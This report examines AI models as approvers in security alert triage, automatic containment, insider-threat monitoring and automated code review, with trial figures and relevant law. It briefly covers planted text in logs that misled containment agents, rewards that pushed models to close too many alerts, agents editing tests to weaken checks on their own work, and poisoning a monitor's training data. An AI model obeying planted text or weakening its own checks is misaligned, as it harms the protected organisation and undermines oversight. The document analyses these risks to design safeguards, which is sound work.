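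Combining several agents is another way to miss fewer attacks. *CORTEX* describes a system that treats an alert as needing action if any of its specialised investigations escalates it. Tsegai and colleagues' data suggest how such a rule might perform. Applied to their five designs, it would have escalated 88% of the attack alerts, compared with 60% for the best single design. But it would also have escalated 14% of the harmless alerts, and running all five designs costs far more than running one.

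Canale limits which alerts the model may close. When Google's models could close any alert if their confidence was at least 0.7, they removed about 90% of false alarms but also dismissed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. He recommends sending alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 straight to analysts and letting the model close the rest only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

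On three simulated networks, the detectors in this version found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It missed four attacks on three new simulated networks, so missing none the first time was partly luck. That result also depended on attacks setting off more than one alert. The model closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but another alert for each of those attacks stayed open.

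No triage agent can catch attacks that set off no alert. The detectors missed 82 of the 209 attacks in the first three networks. They found 14 of 81 attacks of types that nobody had tuned the rules for.

A confidence threshold helps only if the model's confidence varies. The small models that Canale trained reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the threshold did nothing. His training rewards may also have taught them to close too many alerts. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1, while sending an alert to review earned 0 if it was harmless and 0.5 if it was an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more on average whenever p is below 0.4, which is far too high a risk of ignoring a break-in. In all six training runs with these or similar rewards, the share of alerts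 from unfamiliar attack types that the model wrongly closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale couldn't confirm that the rewards were the cause.

### What to ask for instead of accuracy

Accuracy is a misleading measure of alert triage when few alerts are real. Suppose a security operations center receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 are real. Closing all of them would be 99.5% accurate but would miss every real alert. A model that catches 95% of the real alerts and closes 90% of the harmless ones would be only about 90% accurate, but it would miss just two or three real alerts a day and leave about 1,040 for people to review, 995 of them harmless.

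The same calculation works for published results. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's own agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents and false alarms. The agent caught 97.1% of the incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms.

| Approver | Real alerts missed, of 50 | Alerts left for people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing everything | 50 | 0 | 99.5% |
| The 95% and 90% model | 2 or 3 | 1,040 | 90.0% |
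| Best simple design in Tsegai and colleagues | 20 | 40 | 99.7% |
| AIDA | 1 or 2 | 165 | 98.8% |
| Amazon's agent | 1 or 2 | 2,700 | 73.5% |

The most accurate approver in the table misses 40% of attacks, while the least accurate is one of the two that miss the fewest. The products were tested on different alerts, so the table doesn't rank them. Amazon's false alarms were designed to look suspicious, while many of the harmless alerts given to AIDA were ordinary email logins.

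People can still be left with too many alerts to investigate. Elastic says a manual investigation takes 30 minutes. At that rate, one day's 1,040 alerts would take 520 hours, or 65 eight-hour shifts.

A buyer should also be wary of the claim that nearly all closed alerts were harmless. Tsegai and colleagues report this share as a measure of how reliable closures are, but at this base rate it is 99.5% even for a system that closes everything. More useful figures are:

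- the miss rate, with the number of real attacks it comes from, both for familiar attack types and for types that the designers hadn't seen
- the number of whole attacks lost, since one attack can set off many alerts
- the number of alerts left for people each day at the SOC's own base rate, including "uncertain" ones
- what the tester counted as real, and whether the people who decided had already seen the model's verdict

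Results can vary greatly depending on which alerts count as "real". *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a SOC with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from true attacks, but another 27% were attack attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. A vendor that counts failed attempts as real has a much easier target than one that counts only successful attacks.

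Begimher and colleagues also compare their agent with experienced analysts, who catch 85% to 90% of real incidents and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, according to estimates from SOC records. The analysts didn't work on the 794 test cases, so the comparison can't establish that the agent catches more real incidents than they do.

### What SOCs and trials have reported

Elastic, which sells security software, describes its own SOC in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*. At first, its AI verdicts matched the analysts' reasons for closing a case about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the summaries. Agreement rose to 92% after Elastic gave the same models more context: the written guide for each detection rule, staff data such as who was about to leave, and the outcomes of the past 30 days of cases from the same rule.

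An analyst still closes the case, usually by clicking "Close Case: AI Correct" in Slack. That probably raises the agreement rate, because analysts see the verdict first and agreeing takes one click. The agents also treat past closures as correct, so they can learn to repeat the analysts' mistakes. Agreement, like accuracy, can also be high when a model calls every alert harmless. Elastic describes a rule that fired 50 times with 48 false positives. A model that always answered "false positive" would agree with correct analysts 96% of the time on that rule. The post doesn't report how many real attacks the agents missed.

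Elastic closes some alerts without a person, but it uses fixed queries to do so. In another post, Elastic says these queries remove obvious false positives before any model runs, and that an investigation that took 30 minutes by hand now takes agents under 3.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou), presented at a workshop in February 2026, describes a trial on eight real tickets at a university SOC. Two researchers handled each ticket once by hand and once with an agent they had built, and reported that the agent saved about 40% of the time. Their published times add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%. The saving was 56% when they did the ticket by hand first and 4% when they used the agent first. They alternated the order, which should roughly cancel the benefit of already knowing the ticket, but eight tickets are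 too few for a precise estimate.

One of their tickets shows how an analyst can help an agent. An alert warned of an attack on a web server's database, and the agent called it malicious and recommended isolating the host. The analyst told it to look at the traffic, which was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

The largest trial of AI assistance, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), found that analysts with an AI tool finished simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and with 22% to 29% higher accuracy. Dropzone AI made the tool and supported the study, but IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company didn't influence the findings and that the 148 participants were randomly assigned. Random assignment makes this fairly convincing evidence that AI assistance helps analysts. But according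 to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study covered escalated alerts that need a person to confirm a malicious finding, so it didn't test an AI model as the approver.

There seem to be no independent field data from 2026 on alerts that a model closed without human involvement. The closest result is an older one, cited by Banstola and colleagues, from AACT, a system that learned from analysts' past decisions to suppress harmless alerts. It cut the workload at a real SOC by over 60%, but that figure doesn't measure missed attacks. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners up to September 2025 and found that they rarely gave language models full control over stopping an attack.

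### Automatic containment

The argument for letting software contain an attack is that it can act faster than an analyst. An intruder with a stolen password may reach other machines within minutes, so an analyst who needs half an hour to investigate will often be too late.

AI models that contain attacks without human approval can cause outages by taking wrong actions. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models the power to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts in 40 simulated attacks each. The models took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of the attacks, depending on the model. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also isolated or blocked the wrong things.

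| Model | Attacks in which it acted, of 40 | Attacks with a wrong action, of 40 | Average step of first action, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 10.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful largely because it did nothing in 15 of the attacks, which let them continue. When it did act, it made a mistake 72% of the time (18 of 25), compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Barnes didn't test human analysts, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

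Attackers can also use automatic containment to disrupt the organization it protects. If five wrong passwords disable an account, anyone who knows the username can lock its owner out. An attacker who makes a healthy payment server look infected could get the defenders to take it offline. In Barnes's simulation, the most effective kind of text planted in logs and emails misled the models in 15% to 25% of attacks.

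Whether to act before a person has looked depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the damage that acting now would prevent, and C the cost of isolating a healthy machine until someone reviews it. Acting first is cheaper on average when

pD > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + D)

The threshold is about 0.5% for a laptop with C = $100 and D = $20,000, and 20% for a payment server with C = $50,000 and D = $200,000. About 4.6% of the 1,040 alerts that the example model leaves for people are real, so by the formula, isolation is justified for the laptops but not for the servers. But if all those alerts concerned laptops, the SOC would also cut off 995 innocent employees a day, which no company would tolerate for long. The SOC therefore needs stronger evidence than an escalation before it isolates a machine, and a limit on how often it does so.

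The usual compromise is to let software take short, reversible actions within fixed limits and have a person review each one soon afterwards. A workable set of limits could look like this:

- The software takes the smallest action that would stop the attack, such as ending one login session before disabling the whole account.
- It can't touch a listed set of machines and accounts, including payment servers, the login system and the SOC's own accounts.
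- After five isolations in an hour, further ones need a person. This also limits what an attacker can provoke.
- A deterministic check confirms that the agent has retrieved trusted evidence about the machine it wants to isolate. In Barnes's test, only 38% to 54% of actions met that condition.
- Someone has already tested how to undo the action. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed design, requires the agent to write a rollback script for every action and to escalate whenever it is too uncertain.

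The SOC also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the action in time. If isolation expires after 30 minutes, a machine isolated by mistake gets its connection back, but so does an attacker on a compromised one. A laptop can stay isolated until morning, since only one person loses access. For a server that the software is allowed to isolate, the system should keep paging people until someone answers, and the server's owner should decide beforehand whether it reconnects if nobody does.

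## Insider-threat monitoring

An insider threat is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, such as a salesperson who copies the customer list before joining a competitor. An intruder with a stolen password can leave similar traces because they act through an employee's account. A mistaken insider alert puts a colleague under suspicion and can lead to their dismissal, whereas a mistaken SOC alert usually wastes an analyst's time or takes a laptop offline for a while.

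### Six decisions about an employee

Companies that monitor for insider threats typically record logins, file transfers to USB sticks and outside services, emails with attachments, web browsing, and requests for access to new systems. Most of this activity has an innocent explanation. For example, someone who logs in at midnight and downloads 300 files may be stealing them or may be working to meet a deadline.

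| Decision | Who can take it | What a mistake does to an innocent employee |
|---|---|---|
| What to collect | People, including lawyers and staff representatives | Exposes private matters to colleagues |
| Whom to flag | Model, under a pseudonym | Little, if nobody learns the name |
| Whether to unmask the name | Two people from different departments | Makes them a suspect to everyone on the case |
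| Whether to open an inquiry | Person outside the employee's own team | Leads to searches and interviews, and perhaps rumours |
| Whether to restrict access | Model for brief, narrow blocks, otherwise a person | Stops their work and may reveal the suspicion |
| Whether to discipline | Person, after hearing the employee | Costs them pay, reputation or the job |

The company first decides what data to collect, and that limits every later decision. For example, if it doesn't collect the text of private messages, no model can mistake a joke in one for a threat.

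### How anomaly scoring works

Companies have few recorded cases of insider theft from which a model could learn. Most detectors therefore learn what normal activity looks like and score how far each event departs from it. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2026), in *Facade*, describe the detector that Google has used since 2018, which works in five steps:

1. It describes the employee by their role, team, meetings and code reviews, and describes each document, database table or internal website by who has opened it before.
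2. One neural network turns the employee's description into a list of numbers, c, and another does the same for the resource, giving a.
3. Training moves the two lists closer together for visits that really happened and further apart for invented pairings of employees and resources. The anomaly score is the distance between them, 1 − (a · c) / (|a||c|).
4. A filter drops unusual events if several people with similar coworkers did much the same thing at around the same time, since they probably shared a business reason.
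5. The system combines each employee's past seven days into one score and ranks everyone. Analysts audit the people at the top, skipping anyone they audited in the past week.

Facade would give a high score to an accountant who opens a chip design that only hardware engineers have read, and a low score to an engineer on the project, so it can't catch an engineer who steals the design. It also doesn't cover AI agents, which don't have meetings or managers in the usual sense. Agents' accounts now need the same logging as employees' accounts, with a named person responsible for each agent account.

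To test Facade, Google asked 15 employees to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, without telling them which files to open. With ten audits a day in a workforce of more than 100,000, Kantchelian and colleagues found three or four of the 15, a miss rate of at least 73%. Google accepts this because a more sensitive setting would give analysts too many false alarms. Ten audits a day is still 3,650 a year, nearly all of them of people who have done nothing wrong.

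The test probably overstates Facade's performance somewhat. The volunteers were looking outside their usual area, which is the behaviour Facade detects best, and the researchers assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they audited. The test is still the strongest evidence available on insider detection, because the background activity came from a real company.

A language model can also do the scoring. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, wrote each day of an employee's activity as text and trained models on days from people with no recorded misuse. A day's score is the model's average surprise at each successive piece of the text:

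score = −(1/T) Σ log p(piece t, given everything before it)

The text began with a profile of the employee, and the score counted how surprising the profile was as well as the behaviour, so it partly reflected who someone was. Given a day with misuse and a day without from the same offender, the main model ranked the misuse day higher only 68% of the time. Counting only the behaviour raised this to 85%. Even then, identical behaviour scored as more surprising when another employee's profile was swapped in. This can be legitimate, since an accountant and an engineer should open different files, but people with unusual jobs may be flagged more often as a result.

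### How language models build a case

An analyst who receives a score still has to find out what happened. A language model can organize the scattered records and point out events that look suspicious. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) divides this work between two models. Software merges a person's logins, emails, file activity, device use and browsing into one timeline and cuts it into overlapping windows of ten events. The first model scores each window from 0 to 1 on 17 indicators, such as after-hours activity, USB use and actions that don't fit the person's role. It also receives the three most similar windows from that person's past. The second model reads the scores in order and labels each window malicious or benign.

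A case file built this way would give an investigator a timeline and a reason for each concern. It could also make guesses look like findings. The second model's instructions define a risk score above 0.5 in three or more consecutive windows as a "confirmed insider threat", although the score is only another model's estimate. A safer file would quote the log entry behind each indicator, list innocent explanations that nobody has ruled out, and leave out statements about intent.

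The best version caught 94.5% of the malicious windows, but only 48.6% of the windows it flagged were malicious. The test contained 4,410 malicious windows and 5,161 benign ones, so the system must have flagged about 4,400 of the benign ones, or 85%. Its F1 score, which combines the 94.5% and 48.6% figures, was 64.1%. Flagging every window would have scored 63.1%, better than six of the eight versions tested. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains far more malicious activity than normal work does, and they don't claim a false positive rate for real use. All the benign windows also came from the offenders' own timelines, so the test doesn't measure how the system would treat ordinary employees.

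*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu et al., 2025) reports much better results for a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Several language models judge each log entry, and the system weights their votes by past performance. On two versions of CERT, a public dataset of simulated office activity, it caught about 99% of malicious entries and wrongly flagged about 2% of benign ones. However, the system's published results on each version exactly match those of the best single model, so they are no evidence that voting helps. The researchers also tuned the models' instructions on 4,000 entries from one of the two versions.

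Their comparison of models is more useful. Given the same instructions, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each caught about 99% of malicious entries in one version, but DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 2.2% of benign entries and Llama 64.4%. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which tested ten models on another simulated company, likewise found that models with equal F1 scores could have very different false positive rates. A company that changes its model therefore has to measure false positives again, even if the new model detects as many attacks.

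Xiaohongshu deployed RedChronos in its own SOC, where Li and colleagues estimate that it cuts log review by about 90%. They give no error rate for that deployment, even though for serious threats the system can revoke an employee's access to the company network before a person reviews the case.

### What the CERT dataset leaves out

Researchers rarely get access to real records of employees' behaviour, so most published detectors rely on CERT, a dataset that Carnegie Mellon University generated with software. According to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), the popular version r4.2 covers 1,000 simulated people, 70 of them malicious, over 17 months.

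In the CERT dataset, 70 of 1,000 employees, or 7%, are offenders. A detector that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent employees would flag 63 offenders and about nine innocent people in this dataset, so 87% of its flags would be correct. In a company where 2 in 10,000 employees are offenders, fewer than 2% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The innocent employees are also too predictable, because the software generates their activity by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues expect detectors to raise more false alarms among real people, who change teams, cover for sick colleagues and work unusual hours before a launch. *Chimera* (2025) notes that datasets of this kind commonly omit network traffic and low-level system logs. The labels also need care. Angdembay had to correct the released calendars of misuse days, and notes that some actions on those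 days are harmless.

Readers can easily miss these limits. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) calls CERT a real enterprise dataset and treats the CERT results as evidence that the method works beyond its own simulation. The method cut false positives from about 80 a day to 6. At the same rate, a company of 10,000 would still get about 63 a day, and the rate would probably be higher with real employees.

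### From 10,000 employees to seven

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, two of whom are stealing data. Its detector catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent employees. A second model reviews the flags, removing 95% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the true ones.

| Stage | Offenders | Innocent people | Share who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 2 | 9,998 | 0.02% |
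| Flagged by the detector | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Still flagged after the second model | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |

The detector flags about 102 people, fewer than two of whom are guilty. The second model narrows this to about seven, a quarter of them guilty. Each model catches 90% of the offenders it screens, so together they catch 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and miss 19%, up from 10% with the detector alone.

This result depends on the second model having information that the first lacked. If both use the same logs, both may wrongly flag an employee whose work in a new job looks like theft. A second model that removed only half of the false flags would leave about 52 people flagged, of whom 3% would be guilty.

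The period the 1% covers also matters. If the detector wrongly flags a random 1% of employees each working day, about 92% of the workforce will get at least one flag in a year of 250 working days. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly because their work is unusual, and an investigator might mistake the repeated flags for growing evidence.

Before any flag, the odds that a given employee is an offender are 2 to 9,998. A flag from the detector multiplies those odds by 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01), and the second model's agreement multiplies them by 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05), which brings them to about 1 to 3. To be 95% sure, the company needs odds of 19 to 1, so it would have to find new evidence that is almost 60 times as likely if the employee is guilty as if they are innocent. A message offering the files for sale might be strong enough, but a third model's opinion of the same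 logs would not be.

A flag from the detector alone therefore justifies looking further into records the company already holds, with the employee's name replaced by a pseudonym. A flag that still stands after the second model's review can justify revealing the name and checking for an innocent reason, such as a transfer or a new project. It may also justify temporarily blocking bulk downloads, which is only a minor inconvenience to an innocent person. It can't justify suspending or accusing anyone, since about three in four of the people still flagged at that stage have done nothing wrong.

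### The employee's side of the case

When a SOC wrongly isolates a laptop, the user complains and somebody fixes the mistake. But an employee whom a detector wrongly flags may never find out, so the company may never learn that it was wrong. A manager who has heard about the flag may still pass the employee over for a promotion, not knowing that the analyst closed the case. The team should therefore keep closed cases away from managers and delete them after a fixed period.

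Employers also owe employees a hearing before punishing them. A hearing improves accuracy as well as fairness, because the employee may know something the logs don't contain, such as that their manager asked for the files by phone. Telling employees about every flag immediately would give real thieves a chance to delete evidence, so the company can preserve copies of the records before putting the case to the employee.

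Angdembay reports that incident-response guidance from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group behind the dataset, separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it. The inquiry should start from the events. Investigators should write down what they find in the records before they read the model's account, to avoid the over-reliance seen in Bono's phishing trial.

Explanations drawn from inside the model should also be treated with scepticism. Angdembay tested five internal features that were more active on misuse days and that an analyst might take as signs of insider behaviour. Removing them made the model worse at predicting what people did, but no more so on misuse days than on matched normal days. The features helped the model predict behaviour in general, so they don't show that anyone meant harm.

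### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent. Firing someone clearly has such an effect. Flagging an account for review probably doesn't, but locking an employee out of their work for weeks might.

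Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid the ban on automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, an insider-risk score could count as the decision if managers almost always follow it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

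The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change. A Council of the EU note for a meeting on 24 April 2026 shows that governments were still negotiating other parts of the package. The current rule applies unless a final law changes it.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. A detector that scores named employees is probably high-risk, although a vendor might argue that its product monitors accounts rather than people. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell individuals if the system makes or assists decisions about them. The employer has to disclose that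 it uses the system, but these notice duties don't require it to announce each flag.

Those duties were due to apply in August 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that an agreement on 7 May set a new fixed date for the duty to inform individuals. The high-risk duties for workplace systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. Employers should get legal advice before using a tool that searches emails for signs of anger or resentment.

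California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on one may use its output for that decision only if a person corroborates it. The employer must then give the employee written notice that the system was the main basis for the decision and that a human reviewed it. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. In a dispute over human review, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and employees may also win damages.

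National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the act doesn't define "primarily relies". The reviewer may also corroborate an output with the same data that produced it, but rereading the logs can confirm only that an employee downloaded 300 files, not why. The act exempts firewalls, antivirus software and identity and access management tools, and doesn't mention insider-threat detectors. Since it covers only discipline and termination, it seems to let companies use a model to flag people, and perhaps to restrict their access briefly.

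A second California law, AB 1883, restricts AI surveillance tools at work from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it prohibits using them to infer an employee's emotional state. It has an exception for safety, but the scope of that exception is still unclear.

### Watching the monitors

The people who run the detector are insiders too, and they know how to avoid it. An administrator can raise the threshold for a flag, exempt their own account, or stop one source of logs from reaching the model. They can also train the model to treat theft as normal. Kantchelian and colleagues simulated this by copying the volunteers' attack events into Facade's training data as if they were ordinary work. At its strictest audit setting, Facade could still detect attacks with up to four copies in the data. With 256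 or more copies, it did worse than random selection.

Separation of duties is the main defence. Someone outside the security team, such as an internal auditor, should approve every change to the thresholds, exceptions, training data and model instructions. The logs should go to a store that the detector's administrators can read but not alter. The auditor can plant test events under the administrators' accounts and check that the model flags them. This test would reveal an administrator who had suppressed alerts for their own account, even if every recorded setting looked normal.

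The case files need protection as well, because they show who emailed whom and who worked at night. An analyst could use them to spy on a former partner. Two-person access makes that harder, because an analyst has to request a case and somebody from another department, such as legal or human resources, has to open it. The second person should see the reason for the request and have time to refuse it, or they will soon approve requests without thinking. The system should also log every search, including those by the analysts' managers.

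Masking replaces employees' names with pseudonyms such as "user 4471" until two people agree to reveal them. The detector may still need an employee's role and team to score an event, but the analyst who reviews the flag often doesn't. Job details can identify someone without a name, as when a file describes the only database administrator on the night shift in Lyon, so the case summary should be no more specific about the job than the analyst needs. A language model that writes the summary can also copy a name from an email signature. A deterministic check can search the summary for every name in the staff directory.

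## Approving code changes for merging

At Meta, the amount of code in each human-submitted pull request roughly doubled in a year, and the number of pull requests per developer rose by 51%. Each developer therefore submits about three times as much code as a year earlier. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in pull requests to AI agents. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so the share of pull requests reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

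Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that can approve and merge low-risk changes without a person. "Diff" is Meta's word for a pull request. Meta has published RADAR's rules in unusual detail, so the system is a good example of how to build an AI approver for code.

### How RADAR decides

A change has to pass several layers of checks. If it fails one, RADAR sends it to a human reviewer. The first layer sorts changes by who or what wrote them, because the later limits depend on the source.

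| Source | What earns it a place | Default risk limit | Does a model read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | People approve the script once | None | No |
| AI model making bulk edits | People approve the setup | Safest 20% | Yes |
| AI agent following a runbook | 60 days without a production incident | Safest 20%, or 50% if trusted | Yes |
| Engineer | An eligible job role and a place on an on-call rota | Safest 5% | Yes |

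A fixed script that renames a function everywhere always makes the same kind of edit, so approving the script is enough. A runbook is a set of saved instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. An agent following a runbook may write something different each time, so each change needs its own check. Changes made with the runbook must also have had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers.

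The second layer excludes some changes regardless of their source. RADAR won't approve changes to open-source code, to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts), or to code that already requires extra reviewers. It also blocks runbooks with "test" in their names. An agent that could change tests without human review might weaken the checks on its own later work.

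The third layer is the risk score. A trusted bot may merge anything in the safest half of changes, while an engineer's change must be in the safest 5%, probably because a runbook repeats the same job and builds up a record, while an engineer's changes can range from fixing a typo to rewriting the payment code. Each organisation within Meta can change its limits, and one has loosened the limit for bots so far that it relies almost entirely on the language model. The limits are also relative, so if changes in general become riskier, the limit for bots still lets half of them through.

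The fourth layer is the language model, which must rate every part of the change as safe with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A major restructuring counts as a risk and disqualifies the change. A confidence threshold helps only if the model's confidence varies, as Canale found with alerts. Adams and colleagues don't report how often this model's confidence falls below 8.

Bots also have a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, and their approved changes wait for a set time before merging so that a person can object. Engineers' changes can merge as soon as they pass the checks, with a human review afterwards. Changes that also pass a stricter set of checks can skip that review.

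### One dead-code removal and one login change

Suppose an AI agent deletes 300 lines of code that nothing seems to use, and an engineer rewrites two dozen lines of the password reset code. The scores in this example are invented.

| Layer | Dead-code removal | Password reset change |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Trusted runbook with a clean record | Eligible engineer |
| Exclusions | None apply | None apply |
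| Risk score | Among the safest 30%, limit 50%: passes | Among the safest 40%, limit 5%: fails |
| Language model | Only dead-code removal, confidence 9: passes | Finds that an expired reset link still works: fails |
| Daily cap | 140th of 500 allowed today: passes | Not reached |
| Outcome | Merges after the wait, as nobody objects | Goes to a human reviewer |

Either failure would have stopped the password change. But if the risk score had wrongly placed the change among the safest 5%, only the language model could have stopped the faulty link from being merged. A company can avoid depending on the model by putting its login files on a protected list that a deterministic check enforces.

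The dead-code removal could go wrong if something still uses the code. A billing job that runs once a year might depend on it, and the tests might never run that job. A colleague who knows about the job could object during the wait, but only if they happen to look at the change.

### What Meta's results can show

By the time of the paper in May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 pull requests, merged 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. These figures are good evidence that a company can run such a system on a very large scale without obvious harm, but much weaker evidence that RADAR reviews code as well as people do.

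The main problem is that RADAR selects safe changes. In Adams and colleagues' example of the risk score, the riskiest tenth of changes has about 13 times the incident rate of the rest, regardless of who approves them. RADAR's limits are stricter than that, and it applies other filters too. Much of the fiftyfold difference could therefore come from this selection, even if the language model contributed nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not randomly assigned to RADAR. Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to people instead and compare revert rates, which wouldn't take long at RADAR's volume.

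The ratios also don't show how many incidents and reverts there were. If one in 10,000 other changes causes an incident, a fiftieth of that rate would mean about one incident among RADAR's 535,290 changes. With only one incident, the true ratio could plausibly be as high as one tenth rather than one fiftieth. The paper reports that experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, which is reassuring but still an opinion.

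Adams and colleagues also calculate the revert and incident rates per change RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 changes that it didn't merge. If none of those added to the counts of reverts and incidents, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high, or about half the usual revert rate and one thirty-first of the usual incident rate. The results aren't split by source either, so they may include many edits that fixed scripts made and no language model read.

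Meta loosened one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Comparing results before and after could have shown whether more automation leads to more failures. Adams and colleagues say safety held steady. But they give RADAR's approval rate only after the change (60%), and its revert and incident rates only for the whole period, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

They also claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a pull request by "over 330%". That is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%, or 3.3 times as long, which would be about 70%. A separate figure, a 35% reduction in the time spent waiting for and undergoing review, is possible. Even so, simple changes probably get faster reviews from people too.

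### Intercom and the wrong comparison

*AI is approving our pull requests* describes how Intercom, a customer service software company, divides code review among several AI agents. One judges whether the author has explained the problem well, another compares the code with the explanation, and others look for safety problems and faulty logic. The agents also trace the effects of a change into other files. In a trial on old pull requests, the system objected to a one-line wording change that looked harmless to the engineers, because the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

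More than 19% of pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases are now approved without a human reviewer. The AI system rejects large changes and tells the author to break them up, and any engineer can ask for a human review instead.

Intercom's engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to the backend (the part of the software that runs on servers) and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare changes by who wrote them, not who approved them. Intercom says AI agents drive over 93% of its pull requests. If the AI approves about 19% of all pull requests, people must have approved roughly four fifths of the AI-written ones. The human-written changes are also a small share of the total, and engineers may keep the hardest work for themselves.

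Intercom's pilot is more relevant. Just over 100 pull requests went through AI approval, and none were reverted. But at the 0.53% revert rate for AI-written code, 100 pull requests would have about a 59% chance of no reverts whoever approved them, so the pilot can't show whether the AI was a good approver or whether the changes didn't need one. In the first four weeks of wider use, AI wrote and approved another 497 pull requests, but Intercom doesn't give their revert rate.

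Intercom also points out that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. Human review therefore misses some harmful changes, but this doesn't show that AI review misses fewer, because people used to approve every change.

### Cloudflare's cautious version

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has a similar design but draws a different conclusion from it. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven AI reviewers that specialise in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model removes duplicate and doubtful findings. It then approves the pull request, approves it with comments or withholds approval, and blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem. The system leans towards approval, so a single warning doesn't block a merge.

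In 30 days it completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. The median review took under four minutes, and the average cost was $1.19. Yet the company says the system "isn't a replacement for human code review", at least with current models. It says that its reviewers regularly struggle with:

- architecture, because they don't know why a system has its present design or whether a change takes it in the right direction
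- effects on other systems, because they can see that an interface has changed but can't confirm that every program using it has changed too
- subtle timing bugs, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order

A human reviewer can override the system by writing "break glass", which happened 288 times, on 0.6% of pull requests. This low rate doesn't measure how often the system is wrong, because developers can also disagree without an override. If a developer replies "won't fix" to a finding, the system treats it as settled. This is sensible when a human reviewer also reads the change, but if the AI's approval were enough on its own, developers could clear objections to their own code.

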